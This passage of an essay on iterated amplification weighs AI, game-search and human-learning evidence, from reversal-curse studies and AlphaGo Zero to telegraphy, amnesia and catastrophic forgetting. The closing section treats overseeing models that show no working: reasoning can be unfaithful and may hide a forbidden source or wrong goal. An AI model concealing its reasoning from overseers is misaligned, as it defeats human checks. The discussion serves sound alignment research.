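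They also built a small world of 110 categories of animals and objects, modelled on the real one but with invented words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and warm-blooded became "rony". The model saw 2,200 short articles. If the articles said that gruds are abmes and that abmes are rony, it should have been able to conclude that gruds are rony.

Having the articles in the prompt helped with reversals and with conclusions like this one. But ordinary training also produced some correct reversals here, unlike with the celebrities, perhaps because many related facts pointed to the same answer. Questions about a category that appeared in only one training fact were hard in both conditions, so a model won't always draw the right conclusions from a text in its prompt.

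In Treutlein and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, training worked better than putting examples in the prompt. They had chosen the tasks to showcase training and hadn't tried to improve the prompts. Their tasks also required the model to find a pattern across thousands of examples, while Lampinen and colleagues' documents stated the necessary facts outright. Training may be better at extracting a pattern from many examples and worse at making a single stated fact available for a new purpose.

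Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with a procedure. They invented rules that resemble calculus, such as turning b^x into x^b, and tested the model on combinations of rules missing from training. It did about as well on these as on new examples of the combinations in its training data. With few examples, putting them in the prompt again worked better than training on them, but adding examples steadily improved the trained model. The invented procedure extended to new cases more easily than the celebrity facts did, although the two tests are too different for an exact comparison.

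### Writing out the consequences before training

The same study found a way to make the trained facts much more useful. The researchers had a model rephrase each sentence, including in reverse, so that "trillips are taller than zax" also produced "zax are shorter than trillips". They also gave it all the documents at once and asked it to infer what followed from each one in light of the others. Training on the results together with the originals raised performance on reversed questions about celebrities nearly to the level reached with the documents in the prompt. On the invented world, it often worked better than putting the documents in the prompt.

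Berglund and colleagues had also used 30 wordings of each fact, but all of them kept the original order. The content of the restatements therefore matters more than their number. Splitting the rewritten documents into separate sentences also helped. After reading that gruds are abmes, a model can easily predict the sentence "abmes include gruds", so it may learn little from seeing the two together.

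Lampinen and colleagues describe several related methods. In one, Yang and colleagues have a model pick out the people and things in a document and write new text about how they are connected. In another, Akyürek and colleagues have a model generate deductions from its training documents.

Other researchers have reduced the reversal problem without restating the facts. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping pieces such as names intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better on reversals than ordinary ones. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compares Llama, which learns to predict the next word, with GLM, which learns to fill in missing parts of a text. On one reversal test, GLM got about 80% right and Llama got none right.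 A new way of fine-tuning Llama raised its score by about 70 points. The reversal problem therefore depends at least partly on how developers train a model.

These remedies apply mainly to single facts. If a model learns two new facts separately, restatement might help by putting them in the same document, as Balesni and colleagues did. But 1,000 facts form 499,500 pairs, and useful conclusions may depend on three or more facts. Developers can't write out everything, for the same reasons Lombrozo gives for people not thinking everything through in advance.

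Snell (2026), in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*, treats this as a question of when to do the computation. He presents context distillation as a way to prepare a model for a particular range of tasks, so that it can respond quickly when they arrive. He also describes "sleep-time compute", in which a model reasons about a context before it receives a question. This helped most with questions that were easy to predict from the context, and it became more worthwhile as more questions shared one context. On a programming test, it helped when the model had little time to reason after receiving the task, but ordinary reasoning did better when the model had more time. The prepared notes stay in the prompt, so these results don't show how a model could use them if they were in its weights.

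### Stored statement or understanding?

In these experiments, a model has merely stored a statement if it can reproduce it only from the kind of cue it saw in training. It shows some understanding if it can also recall the fact in reverse, combine it with something else, or use it to answer a different kind of question. A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Balesni and colleagues' models could combine two new facts when writing out their reasoning but not in a single pass, so they could use what they had learned, but only slowly. Writing may help less with reversals, because a model that can't retrieve a name has nothing to reason about.

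Training on written-out consequences makes it harder to judge whether a model can use what it has learned. If the restatements include "zax are shorter than trillips", a model can answer the reversed question by repeating a stored sentence. A better test would leave one type of consequence out of the restatements and check whether the model can still draw it. Researchers also invented most of the facts in these studies, whereas the question for iterated amplification is whether a model can use conclusions it has worked out for itself. Lampinen and colleagues came closest, because they trained on inferences that a model had generated.

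*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) sets a more demanding standard. A model has internalized a document c if its new weights θ_c make it behave as though c were in the prompt:

P_θc(y | x) ≈ P_θ(y | c, x).

The paper introduces a faster way to put a document into the weights. When computation for the update was limited, this method worked better than context distillation and took less time and memory. A text-only model could also classify images using information transferred from a model that can process images.

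If the equation held for every question, a model could reverse and combine the facts in a document as well as it can while reading the document. But it would also miss whatever it misses while reading, such as the answers about rarely mentioned categories that were hard for Gemini even with the articles in its prompt. The student could do better only if the teacher first reasoned about the document and the student then learned from the teacher's conclusions.

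## Can repeated rounds of reasoning and compression build up understanding?

Repeated rounds of reasoning and compression build up understanding only if what a model absorbs in one round helps it reason better in the next. Otherwise, the model gets faster but no more capable. People learn some skills in layers, each built on the one below, and the classic example is telegraphy.

### From letters to words to phrases

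In Morse code, the word "the" is a dash, four dots and another dot, with short pauses between the letters. A beginner hears six signals and has to work out which letter each group stands for, while an experienced operator hears the word as a whole.

Noble Harter began a study of telegraphy at Indiana University in 1893 and worked on it with the psychologist William Lowe Bryan. For *Studies in the Physiology and Psychology of the Telegraphic Language* (1897), Harter questioned 37 working operators, of whom seven were experts, 22 were average, and eight had barely enough skill to keep their jobs. The researchers also tested students every week for more than half a year. The students got steadily better at sending code. At receiving it, they improved for a while, stopped improving, and then improved again, until they could receive faster than they could send.

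Bryan and Harter, in *Studies on the Telegraphic Language* (1899), call learning telegraphy "a hierarchy of habits". In their account, a student first learns to recognise letters, then common words, and after years of practice short phrases. A student who is still working out each letter has no attention left for the words. When her progress plateaus, she recognises letters about as fast as she ever will, but not yet automatically enough to free her attention for words.

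A much later experiment supports the idea of levels. Tan, Durlach and colleagues (1997), in *Reception of Morse code through motional, vibrotactile, and auditory stimulation*, sent Morse code to people by moving one fingertip up and down about a centimetre. Two of the four participants were experienced radio operators, but they had always received the code by ear. Both learned to recognise single letters by touch at about the same rate as one of the two beginners. But the operators could receive sentences at 18 words a minute, while the beginners couldn't receive them at all after 75 hours of training. The operators' experience apparently helped them little with the new signals but a great deal with putting letters together, although four people are too few to show how general this is.

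The plateaus are more doubtful. Fred Keller, who had trained Morse operators for the US Army, called them the "phantom plateau" in 1958 because later studies had mostly failed to find them. *Three Legacies of Bryan and Harter* describes how learners' ability to receive code changes as probably the most contentious issue from the original work. A learner could have separate levels without any plateau if she started to recognise common words while still improving at letters.

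Some learners stall before they improve. *Plateaus, Dips, and Leaps* (2017) reanalyses two classic studies one person at a time, and finds plateaus and temporary declines followed by sudden gains. The declines may come from trying a new method, which is slower until the learner has practised it. *Plateaus and Asymptotes* warns against confusing a temporary plateau with a real limit, since even experts can settle well below their best.

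Typing provides firmer evidence that skills can have levels. Yamaguchi and Logan write that hierarchical control is still controversial in general but less so for skilled typing. According to *Pushing Typists Back on the Learning Curve*, beginners look for one key at a time, while skilled typists read a whole word and prepare its keystrokes together.

In both skills, the higher level uses the lower level's results without repeating its work, and can also correct them. For example, an operator who mishears one letter of "train" will usually still recognise the word. A machine that learns in rounds needs some equivalent way to reuse and correct the results of earlier rounds.

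### Search as a teacher

Expert iteration is the clearest machine example of learning in rounds. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), by Thomas Anthony, Zheng Tian and David Barber, applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect opposite sides of the board. A neural network, the "apprentice", suggests moves immediately. A search program, the "expert", uses these suggestions to select which continuations to examine, and so finds better moves than the apprentice. The apprentice trains on the expert's choices, and the improved apprentice guides the next search.

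DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, also from 2017, learned the board game Go in much the same way, without any human games. Its network looks at a position and produces two things: a probability p(a) for each move a, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search uses both to explore possible continuations. If it examines move a N(a) times, the network's new target for that move is, in the simplest version,

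π(a) = N(a) / Σ_b N(b).

Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 40% and another 10%. The search examines continuations 1,600 times, 200 times for the first move and 1,200 for the second, because the second keeps leading to good positions. The training targets are each move's share of the search, 12.5% and 75%. After training on them, the network will favour the second move in similar positions before any search.

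The program also plays each game against itself to the end. If z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty for large weights. The first term teaches the network who tends to win from a position, and the second teaches it the moves that the search preferred.

Knowledge can accumulate in this loop because each search starts from judgements that include the results of earlier searches. Suppose a Go network can recognize that a group of stones is lost only when the capture is at most two moves away. A search that looks two moves ahead can then detect the loss four moves away. If the network is trained to recognize this without searching, the next search can detect the loss six moves away. Christiano and colleagues compare the process to dynamic programming, a method that solves a large problem by storing the answers to smaller ones.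 The loop uses a neural network instead of a table of stored answers, so it can also apply what it has learned to new positions.

AlphaZero used this method for chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go. The method also works without an opponent. In a comment on *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Christiano points out that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, uses it on single-player games.

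### How much of the search the network absorbs

Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero's network with and without search. The full program had an Elo rating of 5,185, and the network alone had 3,055. By the usual formula, this gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, although the formula is unreliable for so large a gap. Leela's chess network was also weaker without search, but by only 566 points.

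The network alone was nevertheless very strong. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 used search and had a rating of 3,144. Two years later, a network could play almost as well without search, judging each position once. This is good evidence that repeated rounds can turn the results of slow thinking into fast judgement, at least in Go. The textbook *Learning to Play* likens learned networks to System 1 and planning to System 2, but adds that nobody knows how similar human and artificial thought processes are.

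In this loop, the rules of Go determined who won, so game results could correct the network's errors. If the network overrated some kind of position, the program would tend to lose from it, and the results would lower its estimate. But that works only for positions the program reaches. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that had learned in largely the same way. The opponent eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, partly by luring it into surrounding a group of stones in an unusual ring. KataGo had seldom met such positions when it played itself, so it had not lost enough games from them to correct its mistakes.

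### Accumulating answers without a score

Christiano and colleagues say iterated amplification differs from expert iteration mainly because it has no external score. Their 2018 experiments tested whether the loop could still work when guided only by a way of splitting questions and combining the answers.

One of their five tasks uses a table σ that sends each of 64 items to another item. The question is where an item x ends up after k steps, written σ^k(x). A hand-written program, which stands in for the person, splits the question in half:

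σ^{2k}(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)).

The program can look up single steps in the table, so it can work out two steps by itself. The assistant learns from many such answers to give the result of two steps immediately. The program can then find the result of four steps by consulting the assistant twice, and the assistant learns to do four at once. The process repeats for eight, 16 and 32 steps, after which the assistant directly answers a question that would otherwise take a long series of lookups. If the number of steps is odd, the program adds one more step at the end.

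The other tasks were finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points, finding the labelled point connected to a given one, evaluating a variable defined in terms of other variables, and adding up the values that match a pattern. The assistant always started by giving random answers. At first it could learn only from questions that the program answered without its help, and learning from them gradually made it useful for harder questions.

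To reduce the expert help needed, the researchers trained a second network to imitate how the program split questions and combined answers. This network needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations, depending on the task, while training an assistant directly on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Iterated amplification learned the tasks almost as quickly as direct training, using about twice as much computation per question and no answer key for the hard questions. This is an important advantage if people can demonstrate how to split a problem much more easily than they can solve it.

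The assistant was always less accurate than the team it imitated, and the team was slightly less accurate at each level than the assistant had been at the level below. To make training more stable, the team consulted an average of recent versions of the assistant instead of the latest one.

The conditions were also very favourable. The program's way of splitting a question was correct by design, and it always got the right answer when it looked up a basic fact, such as whether two points were connected. For shortest routes, it took two suggestions from the assistant for the next point, checked that each was adjacent to the current point, and kept the one that seemed closer to the destination. If the answers were inconsistent, it could return a question mark. A person who asks an assistant whether a new transport system will be good for a city can't look up the basic facts with such certainty,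 and might split the question badly.

### A thousand days or a thousand helpers

The experiments also left open whether people can split difficult questions at all. People usually discuss this by imagining a person who can hand parts of a question to copies of herself, who can do the same with their parts, without limit. Christiano calls this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Each copy works only briefly, but the group can do an enormous amount of work.

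Some questions, such as where to live, suit this arrangement. One copy can check a neighbourhood's rents, another its crime and a third its parks. Other copies can combine these reports and compare neighbourhoods in pairs until one remains.

It is less clear how the group would handle a question that needs years of study. One person who could think for 8,192 days would have more than 22 years, enough to master a new subject and then use it, while none of 8,192 people with one day each would have time to master it. Critics compare them to scientists who each have a week and spend it catching up on everyone else's results before handing over to a successor, so nobody ever gets to the research.

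Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gives the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a hard case. Ramanujan could hear a difficult problem and immediately know the form of the answer. When asked how he did this, he said he had asked himself what kind of answer it should be, and a continued fraction had come to mind. Shah says this doesn't sound like something one could split into parts and seems to require "magic flashes of intuition".

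In *Intuition*, Rafael Harth argues that intuition isn't a special way of thinking, because people are unaware of most steps in any kind of thinking. Someone who catches a ball doesn't know how she worked out where it would land. People call a result intuitive when they can't explain afterwards how they reached it. Harth describes a mind as having a library of primitives, operations it performs without conscious steps. Most people have one for catching a ball, and a chess professional has many for judging positions.

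This makes Ramanujan less mysterious, but it also strengthens the objection. The members of HCH can break a question down only into primitives they already have. Developing new ones usually takes talent and long experience with many problems, and a helper who works only briefly can't get that experience. The group could start with an expert, but according to Harth it could not add much to her library of primitives.

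### Was it really a flash?

Ramanujan's best-known flash shows how much experience can explain. A friend read him a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where the numbers below house x add up to the same total as those above it. The street has between 50 and 500 houses. Setting the two totals equal gives

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

If u = 2n + 1 and v = 2x, this becomes

u² − 2v² = 1.

This is a case of Pell's equation. The solutions are fractions u/v very close to √2 that appear in its continued fraction: 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on. The fourth gives n = 288 and x = 204, which solves the puzzle.

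An experienced number theorist could plausibly see most of this within a minute, and continued fractions were one of Ramanujan's main subjects. Bruce Berndt, who went through the 3,542 results in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step. Even his famous remark that 1729 is the smallest number expressible as the sum of two cubes in two ways came from something he had written down years earlier.

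So at least some of the flashes of insight had explicit steps behind them, which a team could follow more slowly. But Ramanujan could find those steps quickly because he had spent years on such problems. This history is evidence against the idea that his reasoning could not be split up, and for Harth's claim that it took long experience.

### How training could supply the experience

Christiano has answered objections of this kind in exchanges with others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who doubts the proposal. Yudkowsky gave calculus as an example of understanding that a series of helpers couldn't share if each worked only briefly. Christiano replied that people can write down anything they can formalise and divide the work among many helpers. Intuition then gives people a faster way to reach the results of the formal method, and he thinks amplification works well in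 exactly this case.

On this view, the helpers don't need years of experience because the assistant gains that experience during training. HCH involves no training, so its members keep the primitives they started with. But in iterated amplification, each helper is a copy of a network that has learned from a huge number of earlier answers. AlphaGo Zero's network acquired excellent judgement about Go this way, although each search lasted only moments. The assistants in the 2018 experiments may also have gained primitives of their own, since Christiano and colleagues suggest they could learn shortcuts that treat a problem as a whole.

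This is a good answer to Harth as long as the team can reach the right conclusions slowly. Otherwise, the assistant has no correct answers from which to learn a faster method. In Go, a long enough search would find the best move, so the network has something to approximate. It is less clear whether a large team without scientific intuition could work out which of several untested theories is most promising.

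Christiano suggests that a team could replace a flash of insight with a search through many possible ideas, because evaluating an idea is often easier than having it. Mathematicians have verified most of Ramanujan's results, though few could have found them. The search would be extremely slow, but Christiano thinks this matters less than it seems, because developers run only one level of the tree of helpers per round and train the assistant on the results. He also acknowledges that a search powerful enough to find brilliant ideas may find bad ones that fool whoever evaluates them, so the team would have to be very good at evaluation.

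Wei Dai, who has discussed the proposal with Christiano for years, raised an objection that the team can't easily overcome by searching. A person may have learned a skill that exists only as connections in her brain, and that she can use only in the kind of situation where she learned it. She can't split it into questions for others because she can't state it. Christiano accepts that the team would have to learn the skill again from the original evidence. He thinks the important question is whether people who had never learned it could develop it, given that evidence and enough helpers, but nobody has shown that they could.

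### What reasoning can't replace

Developers have trained language models on nearly everything people have written, yet they don't seem able to improve the models without limit by alternating thought and training. They rely mainly on reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. In 2026, Wei Dai offered three possible explanations: the models may have a flaw, people may not reason well enough for HCH ever to have worked, or no reasoner may be able to improve without limit by thinking alone.

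One reply was that reasoning can't make up for missing evidence. A team that wants to know whether a drug works can reason about its chemistry for years, but it will usually learn more from a trial, and at less cost. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow until the forecast is useless, however well the forecaster reasons.

Another reply was that current training already partly resembles the loop. A model works on a mathematics problem at length, a program checks the answer, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. The model can then solve such problems more quickly and attempt harder ones. This process is much closer to expert iteration than to the 2018 experiments, though it uses a checker instead of the rules of a game.

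Developers' use of reinforcement learning with checked answers is only weak evidence against iterated amplification. They have little reason to skip a check where an easy and reliable one exists, and Christiano proposed iterated amplification for questions where none exists. But the success of reinforcement learning with checks doesn't show that repeated amplification and distillation would work without them.

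### Gains, losses and repairs

With or without an outside check, a round helps only if amplification adds more ability than distillation removes. Both amounts can change from round to round. Early in training, even a simple search improves greatly on a poor network, and the network can easily learn the improvement. Later, the remaining improvements may depend on details that the network can't learn.

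The loop stops improving when the gain from reasoning (a) equals the loss from distillation (d), which can happen even when both are large. If AlphaGo Zero's final network had stopped improving, search would still have added 2,130 Elo points in every round, and distillation would have lost all of them. A large gap between slow and fast performance therefore doesn't show that another round would help. A network with more capacity might restart improvement, just as a learner on a plateau may need a new method instead of more practice.

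Losses also accumulate. Suppose that each round preserves 95% of the assistant's correct answers and never repairs a wrong one. After ten rounds, the share that remains is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60,

or about 60%. A loss that seems minor in one round would ruin a long series.

Now suppose that amplification also corrects a share r of the wrong answers in each round. If c_n is the share of answers that are correct after n rounds, then

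c_{n+1} = 0.95c_n + r(1 − c_n).

With r = 0.2, an assistant that starts with every answer correct still has about 81% correct after ten rounds. In the long run it settles at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.05), or 80%, and it would eventually reach the same level from a much worse start. Over many rounds, regular repair therefore matters more than starting with perfect answers.

Errors compound fastest when one answer depends on several others. In the task with the table, the team has to get two answers from the assistant right to double the number of steps. If the assistant copies the team correctly 99% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, its accuracy after d levels is

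0.99^(2^d − 1).

The figure is 99% after one level, but 0.99^31, or about 73%, after five. The actual experiments lost only a little accuracy at each level, so the assistant must have copied the team more reliably than this, or its errors must have overlapped.

The simplest way to repair errors is to give the same subquestion to several copies of the assistant and compare their answers. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* calls this reliability amplification. If each of three copies is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority answer is right about 99.3% of the time. But copies of one network will often make the same mistake, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. Filtering a teacher's answers by agreement has the same problem. An independent check can catch shared mistakes, such as checking against the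 map in the shortest-route task or using the final result in Go.

Without such checks, an early mistake can carry into every later round. Suppose the security assistant wrongly learns in the second round that a certain type of server needs no updates. In the third round, a person asks how to protect a hospital's records, and one copy of the assistant reports that the servers are safe. She combines this with other answers into a plan that looks sensible, and the next assistant trains on it. By the fifth round, the assistant may recommend such plans immediately, without anyone asking about updates. Correcting the original answer will then not be enough, because the assistant has also learned from every plan that depended on it.

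## Where does human practice differ from training a network?

Distillation from written reasoning starts with explicit steps, but much human skill doesn't. Although a telegraph student can begin with a printed table of dots and dashes, nobody learns a first language from a printed grammar. Most native speakers can't say what rules they follow, as Augusto (2011) points out in *Unconscious knowledge*, yet they speak fluently and are very good at spotting mistakes. People and networks also differ in how they store what they learn, what feedback they learn from, and how much of the slow method they keep.

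### Rules that nobody stated

Psychologists use the term "implicit learning" for picking up a pattern without trying to and without being able to describe it. Arthur Reber began studying it in the 1960s with invented grammars. One uses the letters M, R, T, V and X and restricts which can follow which. MTTVRX and VXVT, for example, are grammatical. Participants study some grammatical strings and then judge new ones. They are typically right about 65% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but they can't state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously worked out the structure of the grammar.

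Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, suspected that people simply remember which pairs of letters they have seen. Some participants studied 20 whole strings for ten minutes, while others studied only the pairs that made up those strings. The two groups judged new strings about equally well, leaving aside strings with an illegal first or last letter. In another experiment, people did very badly on strings whose pairs were all legal but in the wrong places. In a third, people could consciously recognise enough of the legal pairs to explain their scores.

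Other evidence suggests that people can learn more than pairs. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* tested people on rules that connect items far apart in a sequence. People who thought they were guessing still tended to choose the grammatical sequence, often even when they were trying to pick the one that broke the pattern. But three experiments in *Assessing processing-based measures of implicit statistical learning* (Jenkins, Leung and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence of grammar learning in people's reaction times, which require no conscious judgement.

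The dispute is hard to settle because a claim of unconscious learning depends on people failing a test of awareness, and a small study can easily miss slight awareness. *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2015) reviewed 73 studies of a different task, in which people search for a T among Ls and get faster when an arrangement repeats. Nearly 80% of the awareness tests found no statistically significant sign that people knew which arrangements had repeated. Across all the tests, though, people scored an average of about 0.31 standard deviations above chance. A study with 16 participants would miss an effect of that size about four times in five.

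Researchers can't avoid the problem by analyzing only the people who failed the awareness test. In an example from *Regressive research*, 14 of 40 participants scored at or below chance on awareness but still responded much faster to repeated arrangements. Some of them may have had some awareness but been unlucky on the test.

### Running a sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people who learned to control simple systems on a computer. One was a sugar factory, where the participant decides how many workers to employ and tries to keep output at 9,000 tons. If W_t is the number of workers in hundreds and P_t the output in thousands of tons, then

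P_t = 2W_t − P_{t−1},

with both numbers limited to between 1 and 12. On about two-thirds of trials, the program also moves the output up or down by one.

Practice made people better at controlling these systems but no better at answering questions about them. Verbal instruction improved their answers but not their control, unless they also talked through what they were doing as they worked. People who controlled the systems well tended to answer slightly worse, which looked like evidence for two separate kinds of learning.

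Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, offer a simpler explanation. A participant might discover that 900 workers usually keep output near the target. Without the random changes, an output of 9,000 tons would stay at 9,000, while 8,000 would lead to 10,000 and 10,000 would lead back to 8,000. All three counted as hitting the target, so she could score very well after seeing only three of the 144 combinations of output and workforce. If a question then asks what 900 workers will produce after an output of 6,000 tons, she may not know that the answer is 12,000.

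In an experiment with 38 students, those who had seen more combinations hit the target less often in the second half and answered more questions correctly. In a second experiment, however, students whose target kept changing saw more combinations than those with a constant target but answered fewer questions correctly. Limited experience therefore explains only part of the gap between performing the task and answering questions about it.

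It is well established that people can learn to do things they can't fully explain, but much less certain that they learn the underlying rules unconsciously. Distillation starts from written steps, which is probably an advantage. Deng and colleagues' network learned to multiply from written working, while an identical network trained on answers alone couldn't, which is strong evidence for that advantage on a narrow task. Some human skills, such as native speakers' grammar and probably most chess chunks, begin with exposure to examples instead. This weakens the analogy, because those skills aren't evidence that explicit reasoning turns into intuition.

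### Skill without memory of the practice

Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues (1993) reported that H.M., the patient who improved at mirror drawing without remembering his earlier sessions, kept the skill for a year (*Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease*). Other patients in the study could trace a new pattern as well as healthy people with the same training. Tranel, Damasio and colleagues found that all 28 amnesic patients they tested learned normally on a task of following a moving target by hand.

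Amnesic patients can also learn to read mirror-reversed words. *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff’s Syndrome* describes the best-known study, which Neal Cohen and Larry Squire published in 1980. Eight patients and six healthy people read sets of three reversed nouns aloud over three days, and again 13 weeks later. Half the sets recurred and the rest were new. Everyone got faster at both kinds. Repetition helped the patients less than the healthy people, presumably because the patients couldn't remember the words. But the patients also read new sets faster, which showed that they had learned the skill itself.

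H.M. did far worse at learning facts. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* reports an attempt to teach him eight rare words, such as "quotidian". Healthy people took 7.3 trials on average to learn them. H.M. hadn't learned any of them after 20 trials, and the researchers estimated that he would need 335.

These studies are strong evidence that the brain has more than one memory system, but they don't show that skill needs no stated knowledge. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that H.M. received verbal instructions every time he did the drawing task and could use them as he drew.

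A language model has no such division. Its facts and skills share the same weights, so training on a new fact can change how the model performs a skill. Facts in the weights can also be as inflexible as habits. Another profoundly amnesic man learned sentences such as "venom caused fever" over many sessions, without being aware that he knew them. He could complete the sentence when he heard "venom caused", but usually failed if the researchers said "venom induced" instead. Similarly, the models that Berglund and colleagues tested could recall facts about celebrities in only one direction.

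The prompt is something like a second memory for a model, because the model can use text in the prompt after reading it once. But the model loses that text when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it or trains the model on it. By contrast, a healthy person who learns that a bridge has closed can remember it the next day without outside help.

### Why new learning can erase the old

In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the brain needs two complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, which H.M. had largely lost, quickly stores individual experiences and keeps them separate. The neocortex learns slowly and captures what many experiences have in common. In their theory, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the neocortex, which can then learn gradually from a mix of recent and older ones.

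In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained an artificial network on sums that involved adding 1, then on sums that involved adding 2. It rapidly forgot how to do the first set. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

A network with two weights is enough to show the cause. Suppose it judges whether an animal can fly from two features, x_1 for being a bird and x_2 for being small:

f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2.

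A sparrow is a small bird, so with both weights at 0.5 it correctly scores 1. A penguin is a bird but not small, so it scores 0.5 when it should score 0. Training on penguins alone lowers the weight on "bird", w_1, to 0, and the sparrow's score drops to 0.5. Training on both birds leads to w_1 = 0 and w_2 = 1, which gives both the correct score, so the sparrow's score fell because training left sparrows out, not because the network lacked capacity.

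In a linear network like this one, a training step of size η on a new example x_B, where the score is too low by e_B, changes the score of an old example x_A by

η · e_B · (x_A · x_B).

The last term measures how many features the two examples share. If they share none, the old answer doesn't change, but the network also can't apply what it learns from one to the other. Overlap lets a network generalise but also makes it forget. The brain's two systems would avoid this conflict by first storing experiences separately and then combining them slowly.

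Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training data. These examples can be exact copies, whereas human memories fade and change. But someone who adapts another company's model usually doesn't have its original training data. Developers can also limit changes to the weights that matter most for old tasks, or keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of additional ones.

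On-policy methods also limited or repaired forgetting in experiments by Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 and Shenfeld and colleagues in 2026. But iterated amplification would have to preserve old abilities over many more rounds than either experiment tested.

Distillation looks harder than human practice, especially over repeated rounds, because a network stores old and new learning in the same weights. The evidence that networks forget is very strong. How much forgetting will limit a large model depends on what old data its developers have and how different the new material is.

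### Copying answers and meeting consequences

The manager in the sugar factory task sees how her decision affects output, and her choices determine what she can learn. She might hire 200 workers once to see what happens. A student model that trains on a fixed set of answers can't run such experiments, although on-policy distillation at least lets a student learn from its own mistakes.

The student also has advantages that no human learner has. Developers can give it all 144 combinations in the factory, as many times as it needs, while Buchner and colleagues' students had only 60 turns. The student can also see exactly how likely its teacher considers each answer. Suppose a teacher gives "wolf" a probability of 80%. Someone who saw only the teacher's sampled answers would need about 1,600 of them to estimate that figure with a standard error of one percentage point, because

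√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,600) = 0.01.

The student network can get the teacher's figure from a single example, which makes matching a teacher easier than learning a skill from experience. There is good evidence for this. Ruoss and colleagues' small chess networks, for instance, solved far more puzzles when they learned the value of every move than when they learned only the best move.

Training a network to match its teacher doesn't correct the teacher's mistakes, whereas a factory manager with a bad rule will see output drift from the target. Distillation looks harder than practice in this respect, though people don't always get useful feedback either. There is weaker evidence that learning from consequences also produces a more general skill, since more varied examples removed much of its advantage over imitation in Chu and colleagues' card game.

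### What an expert can still go back to

People who have practised a skill may find it hard to say what they just did. The psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked experienced golfers and novices how people putt in general, and then what they remembered of their own last putt. The experienced golfers gave fuller general descriptions but remembered less about their last putt. They remembered more when they used an unfamiliar putter with a curved, oddly weighted shaft, presumably because they had to attend to the stroke again.

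*The Influence of Sport Expertise on Response and Cognitive Inhibition* discusses "expertise-induced amnesia" and a suggestion, not yet tested in an experiment, that experts may also forget their own mistakes. If they do, asking experts about their performance would be least useful after a mistake, when their answer matters most.

Paying attention to a practised movement can also make it worse. To test this, researchers give people a second task that directs their attention. In *Reinvestment*, a study of the involuntary jerks that affect some golfers' putting, players heard a tone during each stroke. They then marked where their arm had been when it sounded or, in another condition, said whether the tone was high or low. In earlier work with similar tasks, Beilock, Carr and colleagues found that experienced golfers putted less accurately when they monitored their swing than when they listened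 for a sound. Paying attention to the foot they were using made experienced footballers dribble worse with their better foot but better with their weaker one. It helped novices with either foot.

This is good evidence about well-practised movements, but it may not apply to mental skills. People often calculate more accurately when they check each step. Even long practice doesn't free a person's attention completely. In *Mutual interference between memory encoding and motor skills* (Monz, Morbe and colleagues, 2023), trained rowers and Taekwondo athletes memorised material while performing familiar movements. Their memory scores fell by up to 80%, and their movements also got worse.

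Experts can usually slow down when something seems wrong, even if clumsily. Conway-Smith and West give the example of a scientist who feels certain early in an experiment but makes herself collect more data. A network that has internalized its reasoning has no written procedure to return to unless its training preserved one, as it did in the networks that Tsilivis and colleagues trained on chains of thought of mixed lengths.

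Developers can keep the slow model after training its fast student, but a person can't keep a copy of herself as a beginner. Developers could send difficult questions to the slow model and easy ones to the student model, but the system would need a way to tell which questions are difficult. A fire officer may notice that a house is too quiet, but a student model trained only to answer may not flag an unusual question.

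### Checking a model that shows no working

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 16 as 170 + 112 and gets 282. A reader who sees the working can tell that 17 × 6 should be 102. If the model writes only "282", the reader has to do the multiplication to find the mistake. That is easy for a short calculation, but checking a recommendation about a hospital's computer network could mean repeating most of the analysis, and the reader might still not discover which assumption led to the bad advice.

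Written reasoning is useful but incomplete evidence of what a model does. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 described carrying the 1, but the model had used a different method. Removing the reasoning therefore removes an imperfect check. The loss matters most when the reasoning would have shown that a model was using a forbidden source or pursuing the wrong goal, because the final answer might still look acceptable.

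Developers who keep the slow model could give it and the student the same randomly chosen questions and look for disagreements. If 300 questions produced none, they could be about 95% confident that the models disagree on fewer than 1% of similar questions. But the slow model's reasoning explains only its own answers, and the student may reach the same answers by a shortcut that fails on different questions.

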